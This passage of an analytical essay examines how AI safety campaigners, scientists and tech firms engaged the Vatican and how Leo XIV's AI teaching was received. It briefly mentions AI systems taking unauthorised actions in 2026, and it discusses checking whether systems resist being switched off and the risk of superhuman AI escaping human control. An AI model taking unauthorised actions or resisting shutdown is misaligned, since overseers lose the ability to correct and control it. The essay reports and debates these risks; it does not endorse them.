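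Bishop Paul Tighe, an Irish official at the Vatican, helped organise a more serious set of closed-door conversations called the Minerva Dialogues, after a Dominican church in Rome. Participants first discussed the promise of digital technology, then political polarisation and, increasingly, AI. Tighe recalled technologists saying that AI would "raise questions about the future of humanity" and that they wanted to consult all the traditional sources of wisdom.

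In early 2019, Microsoft asked Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then head of the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, to meet its president, Brad Smith. Paglia's staff suspected that Smith wanted "the Vatican's stamp of approval", perhaps to help sales, but the two men got on well. Their talks led to the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 12-page pledge published in 2020. Companies that sign it promise to respect privacy and human rights and not to increase discrimination. IBM and Cisco signed, but Google and OpenAI had not by June 2025.

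Over the next few years, heads of AI companies often visited Francis. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Aidan Gomez of Cohere both met him. The visits were friendly, but the Vatican wanted a binding international treaty, while a number of companies preferred voluntary guidelines like the Rome Call.

The contacts continued under Leo XIV. Two lawyers co-chaired the June 2025 conference in Rome, one whose firm advises some of the largest technology companies and one who works with the Vatican. IBM and Palantir also attended, according to Duffy and Lamb. In November, executives from Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI met Leo at a conference on children and AI, according to Transformer's *Can the Pope spur meaningful action on AI?* Critics of the industry were there too, including Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son took his own life after interacting with a chatbot.

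Newport's *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley* retells the philosopher Meghan Sullivan's memory of a closed-door meeting at the Vatican in autumn 2025, where she was surprised to see a technology leader in a suit and tie at the optional morning Mass. She doesn't name him in that story, and such secrecy makes it difficult to know what any company has asked the Vatican for.

### Levin's network

John-Clark Levin, who later wrote the commentary on the encyclical, wanted to reach the pope before AI companies persuaded him to be relaxed about AGI. Hart's Verge article *The race to AGI-pill the pope* describes a loose network of about three dozen academics, scientists, policy researchers and priests that Levin had assembled over the previous year. The group, which Levin half-jokingly called the "AI Avengers", met online to work out how to interest the Vatican in AGI.

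"AGI-pilling" is Silicon Valley slang for convincing people that AGI is possible and may come soon. Levin asked less of the Vatican than other campaigners do. He wanted it to accept AGI as plausible and hold a formal scientific consultation, probably under the Pontifical Academy of Sciences or its sister academy for the social sciences. Francis had done something similar on climate change. Levin said he was not proposing any new theology.

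Levin insisted that the consultation focus specifically on AGI, because he thought treating it as one item under AI would miss the point. He compared this to studying the Industrial Revolution through the spinning jenny alone, a machine that let one worker spin many threads at once. The comparison explains his fear, but it assumes the point in dispute, because historians know that an industrial revolution followed the spinning jenny, whereas experts disagree about when AGI will arrive and even what would count as AGI. Levin answers that people who wait for perfect certainty will act too late. This argument is close to Francis's own rule about serious and irreversible damage, so it should carry some weight at the Vatican.

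Levin was well placed to try. He estimated that the people in both the Catholic and AI safety worlds could fit in an elevator. Leo had twice visited Levin's high school in California as head of the Augustinian order, and Levin said that several local priests still exchanged texts with the pope. But Levin also worked as a research lead for Ray Kurzweil, the futurist at Google. Kurzweil has long predicted that people will merge with their machines, the sort of hope that the International Theological Commission criticises. A suspicious official could have wondered whose interests Levin represented, even though his request favoured caution.

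Shortly after Pope Leo's election, Levin travelled to an AI ethics conference at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in Rome, where he met others who shared his concern. He returned in November 2025 for the Builders AI Forum, which supports AI products for the Church's mission. Its workshops covered subjects such as healthcare, education and robotics, so Levin arranged a dinner and a seminar on AGI alongside them. More people wanted to attend the dinner than the venue could hold, and a guest at the seminar offered him a spare place at a group audience with the pope later that week.

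Levin hoped for a few seconds of conversation. But the Vatican merged two groups, moved them to a larger room and dropped the personal greetings. He gave one of the pope's secretaries a one-page letter, expecting a form response at best. The letter praised Leo's work on AI, asked for the consultation and offered help from people who study AGI.

Levin was still encouraged, because everyone he had spoken to at the Vatican had been quite receptive and nobody had told him that AGI was impossible. This is weak evidence of progress, because Church officials receive many visitors with urgent causes and being polite to them takes little effort.

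### Calls for a pause or a ban

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, had already made a far stronger request at a forum in the headquarters of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences on 24 and 25 October, apparently in 2024. McLellan's *AI ethics at the Vatican* reports that he said the Church must advocate pausing the development of AGI and superintelligence, at least until someone works out how to control or align them.

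Levin's request would require the Vatican to study the question, whereas Tegmark's would require it to have already concluded that a pause is needed. Tegmark's request is riskier for the Church, because a pope who called for a pause would be relying on a technical judgment that many experts dispute. But a consultation alone would not slow AI development.

In October 2025, several months before the encyclical, the Franciscan friar Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. According to Transformer, other signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump. Benanti signed on his own behalf, so his signature doesn't commit the pope to supporting a ban.

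In July 2026, a larger gathering met for three days in the gardens at Castel Gandolfo, the pope's summer residence, to discuss AI and nuclear war (Adibuah, 2026, *Vatican hosts 200+ Nobel laureates, scholars for global AI security summit*). The guests included 30 Nobel laureates and representatives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Magyar Kurír's *Világpolitikai vezetők, Nobel-díjasok és MI-szakértők gyűltek össze a Castel Gandolfóban*.

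This time the opening day included a session on the possibility of losing control of AI, with the journalist Maria Ressa among the speakers, according to Magyar Kurír's *Párbeszéd a félelem helyett*. Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, welcomed Leo's call to disarm AI and said that only action in a similar spirit offered hope against all the existential threats facing humanity.

The assembly produced a Rome Declaration, which participants signed at the city hall. ANS's *War and AI* (2026) describes its aim as a vision of international security based on cooperation, human dignity and integral development. Almost any government could agree with that, and it falls far short of the call for prohibition that Benanti had signed. The declaration was always likely to be milder because it came from two hundred guests with different interests, while only people in favour of a ban would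 sign the earlier statement. The Vatican hosted the drafters, but the declaration isn't a Vatican document.

### The Vatican's AI commission

Leo set up a commission on AI in May 2026, the month he released the encyclical. The commission is "interdicasterial", meaning it brings together several Vatican departments. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development coordinates it for the first year, and the dicastery's head, Cardinal Michael Czerny, presides over the commission.

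The Vatican's AI commission first met on 17 June and agreed on a "twofold service", according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican AI commission holds 1st meeting*. Inside the Vatican, members would share information and consider how its offices use AI. Outside it, they would offer a point of reference and support to the many Catholic projects in the field. In his opening remarks, Czerny drew attention to the unprecedented pace of AI and the Church's growing dialogue with the technology sector, according to a summary in the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time*.

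The commission was a coordinating body with no obvious mandate to investigate AGI. But in September, on the flight from France, Leo said it was looking for ways to keep AI from ever destroying humanity. Either the commission's work had grown considerably over the summer or the pope was describing it loosely. If he meant it literally, he had given a small committee of church officials an extremely hard problem, and they would need outside scientists to make any progress.

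The commission also gave earlier visitors a familiar contact in Tighe, who helped organise the Minerva Dialogues and is listed as a member on the Vatican City State website. He is secretary of one of the two departments that wrote *Antiqua et Nova*.

### The meeting of 30 October 2026

Scientists who fear loss of control got their best hearing at a meeting in the Casina Pio IV, the academy's headquarters, where Tegmark had pleaded for a pause. The Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute organised the meeting so that the commission could talk directly with researchers. 24 Chasa's *Папа Лъв XIV призова за диалог между науката и етиката*, which draws on the Holy See's press office, lists preserving real human control over increasingly autonomous systems among the main questions on the agenda. The participants also discussed jobs, inequality and the concentration of technological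 power.

Stuart Russell, one of the speakers, said that the leading developers were trying to build superhuman machines and admitted that, if they succeeded, "there's a good chance that every human being will die". He wanted the industry to switch to approaches that lead to systems "guaranteed to remain under control", as quoted in Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*.

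Russell's warning depends on what developers admit about the danger and on whether they are right. Their admissions are a matter of record, but they are only partial evidence of the danger. Developers know their systems well, though they may have reasons to exaggerate the power of what they sell.

Tegmark quoted unnamed chief executives who had predicted that AI would be in charge instead of humans, and that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. He thought the Vatican could use "strong moral leadership" to steer AI development onto a better path. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who spoke later, said he agreed with many of the proposals Tegmark suggested the commission make.

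Marcus has spent years criticising exaggerated claims about AI, but in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) he says he agreed most profoundly with Russell's view that "the current path is untenable". That could mean that the path will never produce trustworthy machines, not necessarily that it leads to extinction. The two men could therefore support the same advice to the commission without sharing a forecast, which is useful for a Church that can't judge the forecasts itself.

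Valérie Pisano, who runs the Canadian research institute Mila, asked for safer technical designs along with laws and international treaties. She also said that AI "never will" be alive, which is close to the Vatican's own view of machines. Benanti, who chaired the morning session, said that people had agreed on principles for years, and that those who build and study these systems were now asking for binding rules, institutions able to check compliance, and a person who answers for every decision in which a machine takes part.

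Vatican News' *IA, llamamiento a favor de las normas y la responsabilidad humana* says the most controversial question of the day was whether superhuman systems might escape control. The researchers still disagreed about this at the end, but they agreed on the need for verifiable guarantees and legal responsibility. The article adds that the aim is not to stop innovation. Russell had made a more specific and much more demanding request, that developers stop trying to build superhuman machines.

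Czerny told the scientists that he wanted to move from ideas to possible policies and actions. "Who should do what?" he asked. The day of discussion, with about twenty guests, did not settle that question. It ended with a short film, which the Future of Life Institute had helped produce, about the dangers of an AI race. The meeting was not a formal consultation, but it moved the Vatican closer to what Levin had asked for, a longer investigation in which scientists from around the world would examine AGI and report to the pope.

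### Influence and the order of events

Levin's letter can't have prompted the Vatican's first mentions of AGI and existential risk, because *Antiqua et Nova* mentioned both in January 2025, about ten months before Levin handed over the letter. Willison (2025) quoted the document's paragraph on AGI online two days after its publication.

Tegmark is a better candidate. If he spoke in October 2024, he did so inside the Vatican, about three months before the note came out, to an audience that included church officials. But Francis approved the text in mid-January, so much of it probably existed by the time of the forum. Tegmark also talked about control and alignment and wanted a pause, whereas the note's warning about extinction starts from weapons and includes no call to pause AGI. Someone who had taken the argument from him would probably have kept more of it.

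People in the AI industry could plausibly have brought the subject to the Vatican before the campaigners did, through the Minerva Dialogues. Tighe heard technologists there raise questions about humanity's future over several years, and his department then helped write the note. But no source traces the note's sentence about "some AI researchers" to those conversations, and the Vatican could also have learned about such researchers from newspapers in 2023 or 2024.

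Levin's effort failed most clearly with the encyclical, which appeared six months after his letter and did not explicitly mention AGI. He called the omission surprising. Field also notes in *The Pope isn't AGI-pilled* that the encyclical does not discuss superintelligent AI. The Vatican must have known about the subject, since the earlier note had discussed AGI and Benanti had signed a statement about superintelligence.

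The lateness of Levin's visit only partly explains the omission. In December 2025, people in touch with the Vatican expected the encyclical within weeks, so a draft was probably well advanced when he visited. But Leo didn't sign it until the following May, which left plenty of time to add a paragraph. He or his drafters may have thought the forecasts too uncertain for an encyclical, or may have preferred to concentrate on harms that people already suffer.

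Levin suspected the companies and claimed they had been flooding into the Vatican to promote their own priorities on AI and AGI. Hart found this credible but hard to verify. The Journal's history shows that the companies had excellent access and that some opposed a binding treaty, but it doesn't describe any company asking the Church to keep quiet about superintelligence.

Despite the companies' access to the Vatican, Leo has called for firm rules and independent oversight, which several of them had hoped to avoid. *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone* (Wagman, 2026) quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic conceding at the launch of the encyclical that the incentives of AI companies "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". A lobbyist for lighter rules would be unlikely to say this, though a company may also gain goodwill by admitting its faults in front of the pope.

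Leo finished some of his texts before the meetings where people heard them, so those meetings could not have shaped them. His message to the June 2025 Rome conference was dated the Tuesday before it, according to *Pope Leo wades into business regulation* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), and the two-day conference ended that Friday. Executives could have influenced the message through earlier contacts, but not through anything they said at the conference.

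Catholic Culture's *Holy See is open to dialogue on AI, papal message emphasizes* (2026) reports that Cardinal Parolin, writing on Leo's behalf in July 2026, said the encyclical "was born from his listening" to scientists, engineers, politicians, parents and teachers, among others. The Vatican itself thus says that outsiders mattered, but the list is too broad to show which of them mattered most. Leo could also have listened carefully to someone and then left out what he heard.

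Leo spoke more plainly about control and catastrophe in late August and September 2026. In those same months, AI systems took unauthorised actions, the assembly at Castel Gandolfo discussed loss of control while the pope was staying there, and Amodei gave his warning about the internet. Any of these could have affected him, and so could the letter from November, if he ever read it. They all point the same way, so the order of events can't show how much each one influenced him.

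The best-documented influences on the pope's strongest words about extinction are the reporter's question on the plane and the day's news. Campaigners may have influenced him indirectly by helping to put the subject in the news.

Four days before that flight, Leo had asked the Pontifical Academy of Sciences to help anticipate the dangers of AI, as Aleteia's *The future of science according to Pope Leo XIV* (2026) reports. Levin had proposed the same academy as host for the consultation. Leo's request resembled Levin's, but it also covered climate change and didn't single out AGI, and popes had been asking the academy for advice on dangerous technology long before Levin was involved.

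On the morning of the October meeting, Marcus endorsed Pisano's complaint that people were mistaking one path for an inevitable one. Shortly afterwards, Leo told the same group that the future of AI was not predetermined. He had said nearly the same in December 2025, so the resemblance does not show that he had taken up their point.

His preference for a reliable system over a powerful one that nobody can control is more suggestive. It was new in his speeches and matches what Russell has argued for years. Whoever prepared the address would have known who was coming and may well have chosen a theme to suit them. When greeting the guests in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) even thanked them for their concerns and proposals. Yet reports of the address do not mention extinction, Russell's main reason for the preference.

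The campaigners' growing access is much easier to demonstrate than their influence. In November 2025 Levin could only hand his letter to a secretary. Less than a year later, an AI safety campaign group was helping a papal academy choose who would speak to the Vatican's commission. Historians can trace scientists' influence further in the nuclear case, because John Paul II asked for a study and then sent the scientists' statement to the United Nations. To show similar influence on papal teaching about superintelligence, they would need a papal text that adopts a recommendation from the scientists, or a drafter's account of where a passage came from.

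### What advocates hope a papal statement would do

People who want Pope Leo to speak about superintelligence hope he would change what others are willing to do, since he can't regulate AI laboratories himself. They differ on whom they hope he would influence.

Some advocates hope the Vatican can influence governments. There are 1.4 billion Catholics, and Hart suggests that the Vatican's neutrality and wide connections could help it mediate between the United States and China. But the Holy See has long lacked formal diplomatic relations with Beijing, which would seriously limit its ability to do so.

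The pope has more obvious openings in Washington. A State Department official told Transformer in December 2025 that the department was talking to the Vatican before the encyclical. Vice President Vance, a Catholic, had said that the American government was not equipped to provide moral leadership on AI and that he thought the Church was. He has also repeatedly argued that too much regulation could strangle AI development, and a politician with that view can welcome the Church's moral leadership partly because it doesn't change the law.

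Others hope to reach the people who build the systems. Eric Salobir, a Dominican priest who has taken part in the Vatican's meetings with executives, told the October forum that people in the industry tend to judge what is acceptable by what is legal. He thought the Church could add a little of another kind of ethics to their thinking. This could matter more for superintelligence than for most products, because there may not yet be a law against building it. An engineer who believed she was risking everyone's life might refuse to continue, even if her employer would replace her the next week.

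The most ambitious hope is that a papal text could do for AI what Leo XIII's *Rerum novarum* did for industrial labour. Transformer credits that encyclical with helping to inspire child labour laws, shorter working hours and Europe's Christian Democratic parties, though Britain had restricted child labour in factories in 1833, almost sixty years before the encyclical. Leo XIII strengthened a movement that already had laws, unions and millions of workers behind it. Campaigners against superintelligence have far less to build on, and the people they want to protect can't yet point to an injury.

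Francis's encyclical on the environment is a less encouraging precedent. It moved opinion polls slightly, according to Transformer, but few could claim it had a lasting effect on climate policy. It also had a scientific consensus behind it, which a statement on superintelligence would lack. That is a good argument for Levin's order, with consultation first and teaching afterwards.

Holding a consultation before writing a second encyclical would take time. Levin expected "a long runway" before a consultation could begin, even if the pope agreed to it at once. In his commentary, he says scientists think AGI will probably arrive in two to ten years, and he wants another encyclical before it does. Leo's first encyclical came out about a year after his election and about four months after the latest date people close to the Vatican had expected. If AGI arrives at the early end of that two-to-ten-year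 range, a consultation that began in 2027 and a second encyclical written at the same speed as the first could easily come too late.

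## How Catholic and AI safety writers read the teaching

Levin wants a second encyclical because he thinks the first is wise about people but deals mostly with today's machines. Other readers of the Vatican's texts disagree with him and with one another about what the Church has taught and left out.

### Calming both hopes and fears

Thomas Banchoff, who directs Georgetown University's Berkley Center for Religion, Peace, and World Affairs, reviewed *Antiqua et Nova* for the Catholic magazine *Commonweal*. He places the note in a line of papal warnings going back to Pius XII, who complained in his 1953 Christmas address of a "technological spirit" that accepts as real only what formulas and calculations can express. Banchoff thinks the note compares people with machines "to temper both hopes and fears" about human-level AGI in the foreseeable future, and he finds its skepticism about AGI convincing.

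Banchoff relies on the paragraphs that describe human intelligence as embodied, relational and inseparable from willing and loving, but those paragraphs don't predict how well machines will perform. He doesn't discuss two passages that count against his reading: footnote 10, which allows for an AGI that appears truly intelligent, and paragraph 101, which contains a warning about human survival.

Banchoff thinks "truly human-level AGI" is unlikely, but whether that is reassuring depends on what the phrase means. If a machine needs self-awareness and free will to qualify, one that did every job better than people would still fall short, and agreeing with Banchoff would be no reason to feel safer.

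Banchoff is also more worried than his summary suggests. He expects AI systems with access to people's messages and purchases to imitate caring friends convincingly, especially inside lifelike robots, and he thinks the departments aren't alarmed enough about this. The departments write that AI cannot replicate authentic empathy, and he replies that this seems true now but may not stay true. He also allows that the gulf between people and machines might close if science explained consciousness and free will in material terms and engineers reproduced them, which goes further than footnote 10.

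But he applies his point about imitation only to companionship, and doesn't consider what a machine might do by imitating a burglar's planning.

### Present injustice first

Another defence of the Vatican is that it takes extreme danger seriously and is right to give most of its attention to people who are already suffering. Carlo Martinucci, a Roman Catholic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, came close to this in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *RTMH*, a long blog review of *Magnifica humanitas*. Martinucci thought the encyclical was about Catholic social doctrine in times shaped by AI, and that its critics had wrongly expected it to be about AI itself. He also thought readers would focus on paragraph 99, where Leo denies that machines understand what they produce, and overlook paragraph 98, where Leo admits that nobody fully understands the machines.

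That explains the encyclical's choice of subject, but Martinucci didn't claim that poverty matters more than extinction. Someone who wanted to claim it could cite Leo's chapter on social doctrine, where he starts from the poorest and makes the treatment of migrants and refugees a test of social justice. The ranking in paragraph 102 of *Antiqua et Nova* would help less, because it puts misuse first, and misuse is different from injustice. Misuse includes a terrorist using AI to release a virus, but it may not include a bank whose software turns down poor applicants, since the bank may not have meant any harm.

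Leo also writes that decisions about AI must consider future generations as well as immediate benefits, which counts against focusing only on the present.

The argument that extinction risk is a distraction depends on attention being limited. Suppose a parliament has time for one AI bill this year. It could require banks to explain to poor applicants why software refused them a loan, or require laboratories to prove that they can shut down their most capable systems. If it chose the second bill, the applicants would still be waiting for an explanation. The International Theological Commission made a similar complaint about transhumanist dreams.

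A good reply in Levin's commentary is that the poor would be among the victims. A laboratory in San Francisco or Beijing could lose control of a system that creates a pandemic virus and kills millions in Jakarta or Nairobi. Some remedies also serve both causes. Before a system is released, independent testers can check it for bias against poor applicants and for signs that it resists being switched off.

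Transformer objects to the encyclical's priorities for a different reason. It accepts that algorithmic bias, water use and control over data are real problems, but says they should not dominate a landmark document in 2026 because so much has already been written about them. This is a fair point about where a pope can add most. But a problem can be widely written about and remain unsolved, which matters to someone who still can't get a loan because of a biased algorithm.

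None of these writers tries to measure whether worry about extinction takes help away from the poor. Limited attention is a better reason for putting extinction late in a document than for leaving it out. Leo's encyclical is 82 pages long, so one more paragraph would have taken little space from its discussion of refugees, and the departments had already covered the subject in a few paragraphs of *Antiqua et Nova*.

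### Good principles and an outdated picture of AI

Levin calls the encyclical wise and practical, but wants it to begin a conversation. He thinks Leo's remedies for unemployment won't be enough if AI transforms the economy as much as he expects. He doubts, for example, that a 55-year-old laid off from a Detroit assembly line can simply retrain as a nurse in Arizona, leaving behind his friends and his ageing mother. He also asks whether governments should protect truck drivers' jobs when crashes involving large trucks kill more than 5,000 people a year in the United States and self-driving vehicles might prevent most of those deaths.

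Transformer makes the same complaint about retraining, which it considers suitable only for small-scale unemployment. It compares parts of the encyclical to an AI ethics paper from 2022. Mowshowitz welcomes the pope's interest in AI and agrees that people can steer the technology, but his criticism is harsher. He rejects both Leo's economics and his account of machines, so he wouldn't call the principles sound.

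Mowshowitz thinks Leo was able to avoid the subject of existential risk because paragraph 99 treats AI as a mere tool. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds it "bizarre" that such a wide-ranging text doesn't discuss extinction by a misaligned superintelligence, and he regards paragraph 99 as the best clue to why. He argues that someone who denies that AI has real intelligence can easily go on to assume that it will never threaten humanity's dominance.

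Häggström says that academic critics such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru take the same position, often on the grounds that a language model only predicts the next word. He answers that simple parts can add up to something intelligent, as the mindless atoms in a human brain do. A pope can reply that human beings also have immortal souls. Häggström thinks this view is mistaken but respects it as a coherent worldview.

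Häggström may be right about what Leo was thinking, but *Antiqua et Nova* is strong evidence against this explanation. The departments also denied that AI can think, yet they discussed AGI and existential risk, so the denial alone can't explain the encyclical's silence. Levin suggests that Leo may also have been reluctant to discuss dangers that depend on technical capabilities because, as he warns in paragraph 98, anything he writes about AI may soon be out of date.

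The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says paragraph 99 evades the Church's central challenge. He wants the Church to consider what people should do once they are no longer the most intelligent beings on the planet, but he doesn't ask the pope to say that machines have souls or feelings. Ball also thought the text showed the influence of Western academia. The journalist Matthew Yglesias replied that the Catholic Church had probably been first to say that machines don't really think. Yglesias has the stronger argument, since the Vatican departments took their account of intelligence largely from Aquinas.

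At the encyclical's launch, Chris Olah of Anthropic described internal states in his company's models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". Ball thought this flatly contradicted paragraph 99. Mowshowitz disagreed, because a state can work like joy without anyone feeling it. The departments could accept Olah's finding for the same reason, since they themselves call machine intelligence "functional".

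Several other passages in *Magnifica humanitas* apply to machines much more powerful than those the critics think Leo had in mind. In paragraph 107 he writes that aligning AI with human values isn't enough if a few people choose the values. He calls for political involvement capable of "slowing things down when everything is accelerating". Häggström welcomes this as a demand to slow AI down. Mowshowitz reads the same paragraph as a justification for endless consultation, and complains that it would slow the spread of useful products.

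Häggström's reading fits the paragraph better, because Leo doesn't limit the slowdown to products already on sale. But the paragraph doesn't mention training new systems either, so a government could claim to follow Leo by delaying a hospital's chatbot without restricting AI laboratories. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of Leo's call for an international agreement to curb the technological arms race. He thinks the agreement should instead target the most capable AI systems.

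Leo also insists that someone must be able to account for every decision an AI system makes. Mowshowitz objects that this is impossible, for AI as for a human mind, so requiring it amounts to banning such decisions. If he is right, the encyclical is stricter than its critics suppose. Leo never uses the word "superintelligence", but under his requirement a company that couldn't explain a superintelligence's decisions would have no right to let it make them.

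In his chapter on war, Leo rules out handing "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to machines. Giving a system control that nobody could take back would be an irreversible decision in peacetime too, and a Catholic could easily extend the rule to cover it.

One reader of Transformer said that the head of an AI company would much rather hear a lecture on water consumption than a rule against selling advanced models without independent evaluation. That criticism was reasonable in May, but in October Leo asked for independent oversight that would let others challenge decisions about developing AI, which is closer to the rule the reader wanted.

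Häggström also complains that AI very likely wrote large parts of the encyclical. He relies on short reports by two other writers, one of whom points to Anthropic's Claude. Tests for AI writing can be wrong, and for Catholics the text has authority because the pope issued it, whoever drafted it. But Häggström's worry about alignment is serious, because a system whose values might conflict with ours is a poor choice of adviser on how humanity should handle such systems.

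### Fear of AI as the real danger

Some technologists think Leo is far too worried. When he urged people who build AI to cultivate moral discernment, the investor Marc Andreessen mocked him with a meme. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, told Transformer that the outsized backlash against Andreessen showed that Silicon Valley was unusually open to arguments for slowing down. He also expected some people there to "go into attack mode" against whatever the Vatican published.

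According to Mowshowitz, David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI, responded to the encyclical by warning against "handing governments sweeping power". The entrepreneur Blake Scholl called the encyclical a bad take and warned against clinging to jobs.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, makes a religious version of this objection. *Peter Thiel in Rome* (Spadaro, 2026) recounts four private lectures he gave in the city in March 2026 on the Bible, Christ and the end of time. Christian tradition expects a great deceiver, the Antichrist, to appear before the end of the world. Thiel imagines him as a protector who promises peace, safety and an end to technological risk, according to a February report in Fortune (2026). In his view, humanity would have to choose between the Antichrist's world state and a collapse like Armageddon.

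First Things' *When Envy Turns Apocalyptic* reports Peter Thiel's claim that people are using existential fears to bring about an "unjust peace". The headline of Lichtenberg's *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026) describes Thiel's Antichrist as "a tech and climate regulator".

Thiel published an essay on the subject in First Things in July 2026. In the long extracts in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), he faults Benedict XVI for only hinting that the end was near, and doesn't mention AI. He does connect the Antichrist with the slogan "peace and security", from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Leo took his warning, "Let us not sleep as others do", from three verses later. In the "peace and security" verse, Paul says that destruction comes suddenly to people who think they are safe, which describes a careless AI laboratory at least as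 well as it describes a regulator.

On 30 June, at the Aspen Ideas Festival, Thiel accused the pope of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent", according to the National Catholic Reporter. The theologian Massimo Faggioli (2026) explains in *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* that Thiel thinks papal calls for regulation would slow American companies and give China the lead.

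*Pacem in Terris* is the older Catholic text that best supports Thiel's fear of a world state. John XXIII used it to ask for a global public authority because of nuclear weapons. Thiel's fear fits *Magnifica humanitas* much less well. The document never mentions extinction, an omission that the AI safety writers criticize, so Leo can't be using fear of extinction as a pretext for control. He bases his case for regulation on dignity, work and the concentration of power. He also takes two positions that are incompatible with a worldwide dictatorship. He objects in paragraph 107 to a few people choosing everyone's morality, and he upholds subsidiarity, the principle that people should make decisions as locally as possible.

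Still, Thiel and Sacks are right that governments could abuse the powers they would need to control AI. An agency that could enter any data centre and stop any project might use those powers against the government's critics. An inescapable tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, so anyone who takes existential risks seriously has to consider this one too. The risk of abuse is a reason to give the agency narrow powers and let courts overrule it. It does little to justify letting companies build machines that nobody can stop, since those machines could also rule people.

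Catholics have answered Thiel with varying success. Benanti accused him of heresy against the liberal consensus, according to The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome*, a post on a blog hostile to Thiel. That charge is political and doesn't show where his argument goes wrong. A writer in Avvenire, a newspaper owned by the Italian bishops, made a better objection in an article that Fortune (2026) quoted in March, saying that Thiel's description of the Antichrist fits "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress". Such a description is too broad to distinguish a tyrant from an ordinary regulator, such as a food inspector.

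In response to the charge about China, Faggioli sees Leo in a position similar to that of John XXIII, whose *Pacem in Terris* dismayed Western leaders in 1963 because he refused to give the West religious backing in the Cold War. Leo has also asked for an international agreement, which would bind China too. President Xi called for global governance of AI the day after a group of Nobel laureates signed the Rome Declaration, though Faggioli notes that Catholic observers disagree about whether Xi was sincere. Thiel's worry would be justified if American voters listened to the pope and Beijing did not. That possibility is a reason to insist on verification, as popes did with nuclear weapons.

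### Forecasts and the Church's competence

Much of the disagreement is about whether AGI is likely. Banchoff doubts it, while Levin expects it within about a decade. Another reader of Transformer pointed out that nobody knows whether AI is on an exponential curve, which keeps getting steeper, or an S-curve, which looks much the same at first but then levels off. This reader thought papal warnings about dangers many people consider exaggerated might backfire.

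A pope has good reason to be careful about predicting AGI. If he announced that it would arrive by 2030 and it didn't, people might trust him less on the things he does know about. Leo acknowledges in the encyclical's first chapter that science has its own authority and that the Church doesn't have every answer. When Ball attacked paragraph 99, he added the Italian for "and yet it moves", which Galileo supposedly said after the Church condemned him for saying that the earth goes round the sun. But churchmen went wrong in that case by ruling on astronomy. That might be a reason for Leo to claim less about what machines are, and it doesn't support predicting what they will become.

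Leo does sometimes rely on forecasts, though. He wants governments and companies to act on unemployment before jobs disappear, which depends on a prediction about technology that economists dispute. Uncertainty alone therefore can't be his reason for not calling for precautions against loss of life.

Häggström took the encyclical's silence on extinction risk to imply that the risk is too remote or speculative to deserve serious attention, and other readers could easily draw the same conclusion. Leo's remark to reporters on a plane in September contradicts it, but in ten years far more people will study the encyclical than will remember that interview.

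A pope could avoid both problems with a conditional statement, as Benanti does when he demands sufficient oversight of superintelligence without giving a date or a probability. A pope could go further and forbid people to switch on a machine they might be unable to stop, while still leaving the date of AGI to forecasters.
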